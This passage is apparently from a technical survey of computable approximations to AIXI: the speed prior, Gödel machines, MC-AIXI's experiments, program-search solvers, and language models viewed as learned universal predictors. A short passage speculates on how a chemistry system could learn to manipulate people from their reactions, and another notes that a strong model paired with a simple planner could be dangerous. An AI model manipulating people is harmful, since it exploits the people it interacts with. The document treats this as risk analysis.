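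**The speed prior** changes the agent's beliefs instead of its search. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2002 as a computable alternative to Solomonoff's prior that gives slow programs less weight. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a version in which a program's weight is 2^(−length) divided by its running time. Doubling the running time therefore reduces the weight as much as adding one bit, and a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps has about the same weight as a 120-bit program that runs for one step.

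This sacrifices little accuracy. If a reasonably fast deterministic program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But the method still requires an enormous amount of computation. Filan and colleagues show that their prior can be calculated in doubly exponential time, something like 2^(2^n) operations for n symbols, which is a 309-digit number for ten symbols.

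Schmidhuber's original version does better on sequences that a fast program generates, because its running time grows only polynomially with the sequence's length. But it finds that program by a search much like Levin's, so the running time still includes a factor of about 2^l, where l is the program's length.

**The Gödel machine**, which Schmidhuber introduced in 2003, is a program that can rewrite itself. According to *Gödel Machines*, it starts with an ordinary problem solver, a goal, and axioms that describe its hardware and its own code. It then searches for a proof that a change to the code would serve the goal better than continuing to search for other changes. When it finds a proof, it makes the change, which can affect any part of the code, including the proof search.

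*Gödel Machines* presents this as a way to remove the slowdowns that the usual notation leaves out, as long as the machine can prove that removing them is worthwhile. But until it finds its first proof, the machine is no better than the solver it started with, and searching for that proof also takes exponential time.

*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* goes further and claims that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. That holds only for humans who insist on proof. Engineers routinely make a change, measure the result and keep the change if it helps. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, describes his 1994 approach, in which a program's changes to itself have to keep raising its reward over time, and says it worked well in experiments. Measurement takes much less work than proof, but it doesn't guarantee that a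 change will still be an improvement later.

The table compares how many operations each algorithm needs when a 100-bit program solves the problem in a million operations and has a 300-bit proof. The figure for Hutter's algorithm assumes that a separate 50-bit program calculates the time limit. All the figures leave out constants that the proofs don't specify.

| Method | Cost of each answer | Fixed cost |
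|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | 10^36 | 10^95 |
| Levin search | 10^36 | None |
| Hutter's 2002 algorithm | 5 × 10^6, plus 6 × 10^46 for each operation needed to calculate the time limit | 10^97 |
| Speed prior (original version) | 10^36 | None |
| Gödel machine | Depends on its current solver | 10^95 before the first rewrite, or less if a short program can generate the proof |

### What a bit of knowledge is worth

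If search time doubles with each bit of program length, correct prior knowledge that shortens the program by ten bits cuts the time by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The 100-bit search that takes 40,000 years would take 39 years with ten bits of help, two weeks with twenty, and 20 minutes with thirty. With forty bits, or five bytes, it would take about a second. Getting the same speedup from hardware would require a computer a trillion times faster.

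Prior knowledge can take the form of a programming language in which the right program is short. Solomonoff pointed out in the 1980s that experience can provide such a language, because a solver can reuse parts of earlier solutions. If a library gives a 40-bit routine a 5-bit name, every program that uses the routine once becomes 35 bits shorter, and a blind search finds it about 34 billion times faster. But if the knowledge is wrong and useless routines take up the short names, the right program may become ten bits longer, and the search then takes 1,024 times as long.

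Someone or something has to acquire the knowledge first. Hutter considers the possibility that evolution performed an enormous computation and stored some of the results in our genes. Developers could copy that information into an AI system, but he concedes that it might then be impossible to derive an efficient system from a simple formula alone.

Achille and Soatto (2025) prove in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from training data equals the information the data share with the solution, meaning the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's shortest description. They extend the theory to language models that reason in text before they answer. If training raises such a model's chance of finding a correct line of reasoning from one in 2^20 attempts to one in 2^10, the average number of attempts it needs falls from about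 a million to about a thousand.

The theorem gives the best possible speed-up, which actual training may not achieve. Achille and Soatto also show that the number of bits gained can't exceed the complexity of the process that generated the data, so a model can learn little from a simple source, however much data it produces. For human text, they assume that the shared information keeps growing with the amount of text, but less than proportionally. If it grew as the square root, for example, a developer would need four times as much text to double the useful bits.

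### Where the exchange rate breaks down

The factor of 1,024 assumes that a wrong guess reveals nothing except that it is wrong. If a lock with a 100-bit code only opens or stays shut, finding the code may take 2^100 attempts, and knowing ten of the bits reduces that by a factor of 1,024. If the lock also shows how many bits are correct, we can change one bit at a time and find the code in at most 101 attempts. Knowing ten bits then saves only ten attempts.

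Much of modern machine learning resembles the second lock. Neural networks learn mainly by gradient descent, which uses the error to work out how to adjust each weight. Schmidhuber regards the weights as the network's program, and describes gradient descent as computing a direction in which a better program may lie. This feedback is less reliable than the lock's, because small improvements can lead to a dead end, but it is far more informative than a yes or no.

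A better algorithm also reduces the value of knowledge. Finding a 50-bit prime factor of a large number by trying every candidate takes up to about 10^15 attempts, and being told ten of its bits cuts that by a factor of 1,024. Pollard's rho method (1975) typically finds a factor of that size in roughly 2^25 steps, or about 34 million, so being told all 50 bits can then save no more than that.

Program length can also be a poor measure of how useful knowledge is. Hutter discusses RSA encryption, which relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. A short program can decrypt any RSA message by first finding the factors, so AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, needs very little data to learn how. The same program is far too slow for AIXItl. Knowing the factors in advance would barely shorten the program but make decryption almost instant.

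Knowledge can reduce a planner's computation by more than a factor of two per bit if the planner uses it repeatedly. Suppose a 20-bit rule correctly eliminates half the moves at every turn of a game. A planner that looks 40 moves ahead then has a tree 2^40 times smaller. A universal search would gain less from being given the rule, because it could find the rule itself by trying all the 20-bit possibilities, which would multiply its computation by about a million. Most real planners don't search for their own rules in this way, so they can gain much more from being given a good one.

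Sometimes no amount of computing can replace knowledge. Achille and Soatto's theorem applies only to tasks where the solver can check its answers. In the two-world example, an agent that has only ever taken L cannot calculate whether R gives a reward, however fast its computer is.

This matters for the developer in the first section who leaves data about people out of a chemistry system. Suppose the system would need 100 missing bits to manipulate someone. If it has to guess them all at once and learns only whether the attempt worked, it may need 2^100 attempts. If it can tell from people's reactions which guesses were partly right, it may need only about a hundred. How well the filter protects people therefore depends heavily on how much feedback the system gets from them.

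## Programs that approximate the optimal agent, and how well they do

The bounded agents in the previous section keep most of AIXI's generality, but their search times double with each extra bit of program length. A programmer can instead give up most of that generality and choose a class of hypotheses regular enough to average over exactly. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) did this in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, and describe the result as the first computationally feasible agent that approximates AIXI directly. Their program, MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW) (MC-AIXI for short), learned noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker on an ordinary workstation without being told the rules.

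MC-AIXI changes AIXI's formula by replacing the sum over all programs with a sum over models that have short memories, and by replacing expectimax with a search that samples possible futures at random.

### Averaging over short memories

MC-AIXI treats its history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. Each tree checks the last bit, then perhaps the one before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds a probability that the next bit is 1. In the paper's example, the tree checks only the last bit if that bit is 1, and the last two if it is 0. For a history ending in 10, such as 1110, the leaf gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is 1.

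Each leaf estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1 from the bits it has already seen. After a zeros and b ones, the estimate is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), so a new leaf starts at 0.5, and a leaf that has seen four ones and no zeros gives 0.9. The tree has a weight of 2^(−code length), and the code uses one bit for every node except leaves at the maximum depth. Large trees therefore get less weight, as long programs do in AIXI.

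There are five trees with a depth of at most 2 and 677 with a depth of at most 4. For a maximum depth of 10, the number of trees has 182 digits. Context-tree weighting, a compression method that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the sum over all of them exactly. The trees overlap so much that a single large tree can hold the counts for all of them. Each node averages two numbers: the probability that its own counts give to the bits seen there, and the product of its two branches' averages. A new bit affects only one path through the tree, so an update takes about D operations for a maximum depth of D, while adding up the trees separately would take about 2^(2^D).

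With a maximum depth of 1 there are only two trees, one with no memory and one that remembers the previous bit, and each starts with a weight of ½. Suppose the string is 010101010, and the first bit serves only as context. After this string, the tree with memory is exactly 70 times as probable as the other. It gives the next bit a 90% chance of being 1, the tree without memory gives 50%, and the weighted average is 89%.

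The agent chooses its own actions, so it uses them as context and doesn't predict them. It also keeps a separate tree for each bit of the percept to avoid mixing reward bits with observation bits.

This class of models excludes many rules that are simple for AIXI, or can represent them only with very long codes. For example, "repeat the bit from 20 places back" is a short program, but a suffix tree can reach that bit only by branching on the 19 more recent ones. The tree therefore needs about a million leaves and a code of about two million bits, and it has to learn the rule separately at each leaf.

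### Sampling the tree of futures

The largest test problem was a version of Pacman with four actions and 24-bit percepts. With that encoding, a full expectimax tree four steps deep could have 2^104 (about 2 × 10^31) branches, while MC-AIXI used 500 samples.

Its search method adapts UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that also works well in computer Go. It simulates one future at a time:

1. Starting from the present, choose an action that has done well in earlier simulations or that they have rarely tried.
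2. Draw a percept at random from the model's predictions, and repeat both steps until the simulation reaches a point that is not yet in the search tree.
3. Add that point to the tree, then take random actions up to the horizon.
4. Add up the rewards and update the average reward at every point along the way.

The first step chooses the action with the highest score, which is the action's average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus a bonus that shrinks as the action is tried more often. Suppose the search has tried one action 80 times with an average of 0.6 and another 20 times with an average of 0.5. At a typical setting the bonuses are 0.24 and 0.48, which makes the scores 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the second action next. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge on the expectimax values. The agent can stop the search at any time and use the best action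 found so far.

During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees with the imagined percepts and reverses the changes afterwards. Its plans therefore account for what it would learn while carrying them out, which preserves AIXI's reason for exploring.

### One decision and what it costs

At each step, MC-AIXI runs simulations until its time is up. It then takes the action with the highest average reward in those simulations, receives a percept and adds it to the context trees one bit at a time.

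In Pacman, the agent used the last 96 bits of its history, 24 trees, a horizon of four steps and 500 simulations. That comes to about five million node updates per decision, compared with the 10^36 operations AIXItl needed in the previous section's example. The time per decision doesn't increase as the agent keeps running, although its trees take up more memory.

### Where the agent provably learns

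The guarantees apply to environments in which the next percept depends only on the last n steps, according to a rule that never changes. If the context covers those steps, the agent's estimate of the reward a policy will bring becomes accurate. The total squared error grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the average squared error falls to zero.

To act well, the agent also needs an environment where no mistake is permanent. Veness and colleagues argue that under these conditions its average reward approaches the best possible, but they concede that their argument "isn't completely rigorous". The theorem they rely on covers a countable list of models, whereas a leaf can hold any probability between 0 and 1.

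The theorem also assumes an agent that plans to the end of its life, and the search is guaranteed to find the best plan only with unlimited simulations. In the experiments the agent looked between 2 and 12 steps ahead. A short horizon gives the agent less reason to explore. In the two-world example from the second section, trying R was worthwhile only with at least five steps left, so an agent that looked three steps ahead would never try it. MC-AIXI therefore needs a rule that makes it act at random some of the time, which AIXI doesn't have. At the start of training it chose at least 90% of its actions this way, and the share fell over time.

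### Results on small problems

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on nine problems. The table lists the resources with which it achieved optimal or nearly optimal results on eight of them. A step is one action and the percept that follows.

| Problem | What the agent faces | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line maze | Four cells in a row that all look the same | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
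| Cheese maze | A maze in which it sees only the nearest walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | Two doors, with a tiger behind one | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but it must sit to listen and stand to open a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 16 cells that look the same, with a reward in one corner | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | An opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
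| Rock-paper-scissors | An opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | Poker with three cards against a game-theoretically optimal opponent | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

In Tiger, the agent gains 10 for opening the door with gold behind it and loses 100 for opening the other. Listening loses 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report loses 6.5 on average, but opening it after two reports that agree gains 6.7. The best policy is to keep listening until the reports favor one door by two, which averages about 1.08 per step. MC-AIXI, which was given no information about what the doors did or how reliable listening was, averaged 1.12 over 5,000 steps, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

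MC-AIXI needed a lot of experience. A game of noughts and crosses takes the agent at most five moves, so 500,000 steps is at least 100,000 games, all against an opponent who plays at random. The exhaustive program in the first section plays perfectly from its first game because its programmer supplies the rules, whereas MC-AIXI had to learn them, including that it couldn't play on an occupied square. In Kuhn poker, it took five million steps to reach the best possible average of 1/18 of a chip per round.

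The paper compares MC-AIXI with two older programs that also learn from a history of percepts. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum described in 1996, divides histories into groups and splits a group when its members lead to different rewards. Active-LZ builds its model with a method from file compression. MC-AIXI matched or beat both on all eight problems. U-Tree did well on most of them, but its statistical tests were so slow that 50,000 steps could take two days. Active-LZ couldn't run noughts and crosses in a reasonable time, and it learned slowly. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on an earlier version of the agent, had already reported this slow learning. In rock-paper-scissors, that version played optimally within a million rounds, while Active-LZ was still not playing optimally after 100 million. Veness and colleagues wrote their own versions of both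 older programs. They had no public U-Tree code to check theirs against, but they did tune their version for each problem.

Veness and colleagues also tested how much the planning contributes by replacing the tree search with a simpler planner, which tries each available action, follows it with random moves and picks the action with the best average reward. On six of the eight problems the results were almost the same. In rock-paper-scissors the average reward fell from 0.25 to 0.20. The only large difference was in Extended Tiger, which requires listening, standing up and opening a door in the right order. The average reward there fell from 3.97 to −0.97, close to what an agent would get by listening forever. Veness and colleagues suggest that on such modest problems, planning several steps ahead matters less than learning an accurate model.

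*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* also reports a test in which each simulation ended with moves resembling the search's own earlier choices instead of random moves. This clearly improved performance in the cheese maze, so even this approximation of AIXI benefited from a learned heuristic.

The ninth problem, Pacman, was much harder. The maze measures 17 by 17 cells, and the game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent perceives only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and a rough smell of food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and it improved with both more experience and more simulations. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. This is probably because 96 bits of history cover fewer than four steps of this game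 and the agent looked only four steps ahead, so every direction may have seemed equally good. The best possible score is unknown, so how far the agent fell short of it is also unknown.

### A test on random programs

Results on nine chosen problems can't show how general an agent is. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated the Legg-Hutter score by testing agents in randomly generated programs, each serving as an environment. They used a programming language with eight basic symbols and added an instruction for randomness. A short program is more likely to come up than a long one, so an agent's average score over many programs gives simple environments more weight. To deal with programs that never finish, they discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 operations in a step. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed,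 so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

In runs of 100,000 steps, MC-AIXI had the highest score. It beat an agent that repeats whichever action has worked best, and several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead, while the other agents stayed in the same order. Legg and Veness concluded that its model was slow to learn but ultimately the most powerful. Their first attempts to make MC-AIXI do well in short runs failed.

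They then increased MC-AIXI's simulations and memory separately, in runs of 50,000 steps. More simulations consistently raised its score. A longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8 bits, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure. Deeper trees may need more than 50,000 steps of data to become useful, since every extra bit of context can double the number of leaves whose predictions must be learned.

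The test supports the claim that MC-AIXI is a general learner, but the other agents tested were all simple, and the environments all came from one very basic language. Legg and Veness note that a reference machine resembling the real world would produce more relevant environments but would be far harder to build.

### Giving the agent better questions

A suffix tree can branch only on the most recent bits. Veness and colleagues suggested letting the tree branch on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the history, which keeps the averaging fast. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). A programmer supplies many questions in a logical language, and the agent selects those that help predict reward. It then runs context-tree weighting on the answers and plans with Monte Carlo tree search as before.

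They tested it on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people and 5,451 links, taken from email records. At each step the agent could do nothing, quarantine part of the network or vaccinate part of it. It lost reward for using either measure and for every positive test, and gained a large reward for ending the epidemic. It started with 1,489 questions, such as what share of a certain group had tested positive or how often the agent had recently chosen a given action.

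The agent learned to end the epidemic. With weak vaccines it quarantined people at almost every step, and with strong ones it mostly vaccinated. U-Tree and PARSS-DT, another program that splits histories into groups, could use the same questions but didn't improve. Yang-Zhao and colleagues say their agent's behaviour was still clearly not optimal, except possibly in one experiment. It kept paying to vaccinate people who already had the maximum immunity, because none of its questions could isolate that fact.

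The agent's success depended on the choice of questions. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced their selection method with a standard one but kept the same averaging and planner, the agent's performance got worse during training and its behaviour showed no clear pattern.

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) takes this further by letting a person or another outside source add knowledge while the agent runs. Its agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, turns each addition into new candidate models. In tests that again included epidemics, it adapted quickly to knowledge that improved its performance. The paper calls it the richest direct approximation of AIXI to date, a claim Yang-Zhao and colleagues had made for their own agent a year earlier. In both designs, much of the gain comes from the knowledge people supply. More recent designs such as Self-AIXI and AIQI, which a later section covers,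 change the planning half of the formula instead.

### Searching for short programs without an agent

AlexNot, a recent program with no neural network, uses the other half of AIXI, the preference for short programs that fit the data. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes the program. Case and Danger tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change that follows a hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance.

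AlexNot searches for programs that describe the examples most compactly. It changes and selects candidate programs by a process modelled on evolution, and keeps many of them as an approximate probability distribution. A blind search would take far too long, so AlexNot relies on prior knowledge built in as pattern-matchers, which are based on concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and sameness.

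AlexNot's creators, Case and Danger, report that it scores 13.33% on the public evaluation set, using 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. They describe this as on a par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest and over 5,000 times cheaper. But the contest scores come from a private set, and the public score may overstate AlexNot's ability because anyone can look at the public puzzles while designing a program. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural network that won the 2025 contest, and report a score of 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

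Large neural models score far higher on ARC-AGI-1, the original set, than AlexNot's 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, but the scores aren't directly comparable. ARC-AGI-2 leaves out the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, its puzzles usually combine two or more rules, and the large models use far more computing power. AlexNot has only a design sketch, and no result, for ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of small interactive games. AlexNot predicts what a grid should look like but doesn't act or collect reward, so its low use of computing power is weak evidence of how little a program would need to approximate the whole of AIXI.

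Case and Danger see AlexNot as evidence that explicit program search can add something to neural networks, and the combined score gives some support for that. They don't present AlexNot as a replacement for neural networks.

### What "performing poorly" means

MC-AIXI performs well on small problems, though it is often dismissed as a toy. It learned eight of them from scratch to about the optimal level, and it outscored every rival in Legg and Veness's longest runs. But it doesn't scale. Veness and colleagues warned in 2010 that it was unrealistic to expect it to handle real-world images or sound. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits, so a 96-bit memory covers less than one row of it. A longer memory would not help, because the agent would almost never see the same context twice and would have nothing to count.

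Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to collect reward, had overcome this obstacle by the mid-2010s, when such systems were learning Atari games from screen images. Networks can do this because they treat similar images similarly, while a suffix tree doesn't apply what it learns at one leaf to any other. The studies from 2010, 2011 and 2022 compared their agents only with U-Tree, Active-LZ, PARSS-DT and simple methods such as Q-learning, so there is no shared task on which to measure the gap between these agents and deep reinforcement learning. The difference in the problems the two approaches attempt is still enough to show that the gap is large.

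Yang-Zhao and colleagues call it an open problem whether anyone can build a good practical approximation of AIXI, though they regard their own results as evidence that the theory can eventually lead to useful agents. When Genewein and colleagues call universal AI "theoretically well understood", they are describing the ideal agent, not the programs that approximate it.

In these experiments, the model usually seems to have limited performance more than the planner did. Better planning helped on Extended Tiger and the random programs, but a much cruder planner did about as well on most of MC-AIXI's problems, and a poor choice of questions made the epidemic agent perform badly even though its planner was unchanged. The weakness of these models is only partly reassuring about danger, because the search method that Veness and colleagues published works with any model that can predict the next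 percept from a history and update itself on imagined ones. A developer with a much better model could therefore combine it with the same planner, whose description takes up less than two pages.

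## What a learned model of the world supplies

MC-AIXI's weak point was its model, so improving it requires a better predictor. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable predictor can be both almost as short as AIXI's definition and able to learn almost any pattern. A computable predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits. Whatever replaces AIXI's predictor must therefore contain a lot of information, and in practice most of it comes from training data.

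### Why a powerful predictor has to be long

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and predicts the next one. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Every such predictor gets some sequence wrong at every step. A program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each guess. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 1,000 bits, and a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits needs about n bits.

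The sequence that defeats a predictor can look trivial. For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. Writing down the opposite of each guess gives 101010 and so on forever. The pattern is easy to spot, but this predictor gets every bit wrong. A programmer could add a check for alternating bits, but the improved program would be longer, and some other sequence would defeat it.

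Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits are enough. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced enough bits, then copies the next bit from one that matches the history. Such a predictor exists for every n, but no general method can find h, because that would require solving a version of the halting problem.

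### How much the theorem rules out

The hard sequences are adversarial. To produce one, the world must in effect run a copy of the predictor and do the opposite of each prediction. The weather doesn't do this, though an opponent in a game or a market might if they had a copy of the program. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short predictor that does well on everything in nature. Legg points out that simple predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn any repeating string, even if the repeated part is a million random bits.

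The hard sequence takes about as long to generate as the predictor takes to make its guesses, because flipping each guessed bit adds almost no computation. If the predictor is fast, the sequence is too, so we can't assume it would take too long to compute to ever occur. Random guessing doesn't help much, because the generator can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one. The predictor then does no better than chance.

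The theorem applies to trained neural networks too, though they may seem to be a counterexample because the code that trains a network is short compared with the network itself. A trained network is a different predictor from the untrained code. It can be as complex as the code and the training data together, so its limit is much higher. Data from outside the sequence being predicted can explain this gain, but more data from the sequence itself can't, because Legg's predictors already have as much of that as they need. The random numbers that training starts from also add bits, but no knowledge of the world.

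So a learner with short code escapes the theorem's limit only to the extent that its training data are complex. If a short program generated all the data, the trained network would be no more complex than that program and the training code combined, and it would fail to predict some sequence of about that complexity.

Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about prediction programs beyond a moderate level of complexity. A developer would have to rely mainly on testing to find out how good a large predictor is.

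### Training data as the prior

Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights to reduce its log loss. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and the loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,000.

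Suppose every training sequence comes from one of two coins, chosen at random, and the sequences aren't labelled by coin. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance of heads on the first toss, 82% after one head and 89% after two, and these predictions have the lowest expected loss. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss must therefore predict as if it were working out which coin produced the sequence, even though its weights stopped changing when training ended.

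Pedro Ortega and colleagues proved the general version in 2019, showing that a network with the lowest possible loss predicts like a mixture of all the sources in its training data, weighted by how often each one occurs there. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) call such a network an amortised Bayesian predictor, because training carries out in advance a calculation that takes a lot of compute, and the network reuses the result whenever it runs.

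If the training data act as the prior, a developer can choose the prior by choosing the data. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to give networks the universal prior by training them on the outputs of random programs (*Learning Universal Predictors*, 2024). When a universal machine runs random bits as a program, each output appears with the probability that the universal prior assigns to it. A large enough network, trained perfectly on enough of these outputs, would make the same predictions as Solomonoff's method.

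The training data came from random programs in a language with seven instructions, each run for up to 1,000 steps. Each training run used 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. Most random programs produce nothing interesting, but changing the odds of each instruction raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. The prior provably remains universal after this change as long as every program still has some chance of appearing.

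They also trained networks on sequences from random suffix trees, the kind of model that MC-AIXI uses. Context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor for these sequences. The largest transformer, the type of network behind current language models, matched it, and so did the largest LSTM, an older type that reads one symbol at a time. The networks learned from examples the averaging that Veness and colleagues programmed by hand.

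No computable optimum exists for predicting the sequences generated by random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated a rough benchmark from the programs themselves. All the networks beat it without seeing the programs, and larger networks did better. Predictions were worse on sequences from longer programs, as the theory implies. Transformers trained only on these sequences also became slightly more accurate at 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

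The networks had not quite learned the ideal predictor's rule. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed badly even on the suffix trees, though the LSTMs did better. Context-tree weighting works at any length. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have anything like the universality of Solomonoff's method.

### From random programs to human text

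A random program could in principle print a chess engine or the works of Shakespeare, but nobody will ever see it happen. Human text is a much richer source of programs that people care about. Genewein and colleagues argue that books, code and mathematics come from so many different processes that training on them gives a network something close to a universal prior, with a strong bias towards human concerns.

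Their best evidence comes from compression. Any predictor can be used to compress files, because a file takes fewer bits to store when its symbols are easier to predict. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested how well networks trained only on text compress text, pictures and recorded speech. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Text | Pictures | Speech |
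|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (designed for pictures) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (designed for sound) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The largest network beat the specialised programs on pictures and sound, although it had trained on neither. The smallest one in the table more than doubled the size of those files. *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that small networks can do well on several types of data they have trained on, but what they learn generally transfers poorly to other types. The ability to transfer seems to appear between 20 million and a billion weights, and nobody knows exactly where or why.

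These figures leave out the size of the compressor itself. The 70-billion-weight network takes up 140 gigabytes and each test file was one gigabyte, so the network is useless for saving space in practice. Its weights take up about 1.1 trillion bits, so it has room for far more information than the single line that defines AIXI.

### How far the comparison with the ideal predictor holds

Good compression is weak evidence that a network works like Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any competent predictor exploits statistical regularities, so a low loss doesn't show that a network weighs programs by their length. This seems right about how networks work inside, but it matters less for judging danger, because a planner uses only a model's predictions.

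Actual language models also depart from Bayes' rule. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian should never expect its predictions to drift in a known direction. Fabian Falck and colleagues found such systematic drift in leading models. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory describes only a perfectly trained network. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the theory guarantees little about an imperfectly trained one.

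*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how badly an imperfect predictor can fail. Suppose a network predicts perfectly except after one opening that occurs once in a million sequences, where it guesses at random for the next 10,000 symbols. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.01 bits, which a developer would hardly notice. But if the network is used in a setting that always begins with that opening, its next 10,000 predictions are useless. The ideal predictor would need only about 20 bits of evidence to overcome odds of a million to one.

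If the average excess loss is η and an environment has weight w in the training data, the extra error in that environment can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor. The weighted average of this error across environments can't exceed about η. This may help explain how a network can do well on benchmarks and still fail in rare situations. The η/w bound is a worst case, and a real network may do far better. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, and say they then checked and revised them.

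A more basic objection is that a true universal predictor must be able to run any program. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, the probability that training produces a transformer with this ability is zero. One of these conditions is that the transformer always picks the most probable next symbol.

However, in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to execute random programs one step at a time, using outside software to keep long computations within the model's limited memory. The trained transformer then correctly ran human-written programs for binary multiplication and logic puzzles. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns exact universality, because the transformer was tested on only a limited number of programs. Running most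 useful programs of moderate length is probably enough for planning in the real world.

Predicting text is also different from predicting the results of one's own actions. Suppose the chemists in the training records heat a certain mixture only after checking that it is safe, so the heated flasks in the records never explode. A system that treats its own decision to heat the flask as another entry in those records will conclude that the flask is safe, though nobody has checked it. Genewein and colleagues call such errors causal delusions and argue that to avoid them reliably, a system has to act and see the results, or at least use a simulator.

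### What a competent agent must contain

People use the term "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, and stresses that a world model need not capture everything about the environment. A planner needs the model mainly to predict what follows from its actions.

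Some agents have no separate component for modeling the world and learn directly which actions tend to work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent cannot become generally competent, and perhaps dangerous, without learning about the world. Anyone who gives a competent agent of this kind enough different goals can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices.

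The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. It must also satisfy a regret bound: for every goal in a large set, its chance of success is close enough to the best possible. Each goal is a sequence of simpler goals, such as reaching a certain state.

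For example, an agent might face a lever that works with some unknown probability. Before it starts, we ask it to bet on whether the lever will work more than k times in 100 pulls, and we repeat this for different values of k. A competent agent bets on the more likely side. If it switches sides at k = 30, its behaviour reflects a probability of about 0.3, even if that number isn't written anywhere in its code.

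A good but imperfect agent may bet wrongly when the two sides are almost equally likely. For this lever, the number of successes typically varies by about 4.6 in 100 pulls, so the estimate could be off by about 0.046. With 400 pulls, that error falls to 0.023. The theorem's limit on the error shrinks in the same way. If the agent can achieve all goals of depth n, where depth measures how far ahead a goal requires it to plan, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to 1/√n, so planning four times as far ahead halves the limit. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, the limit is too loose to be informative.

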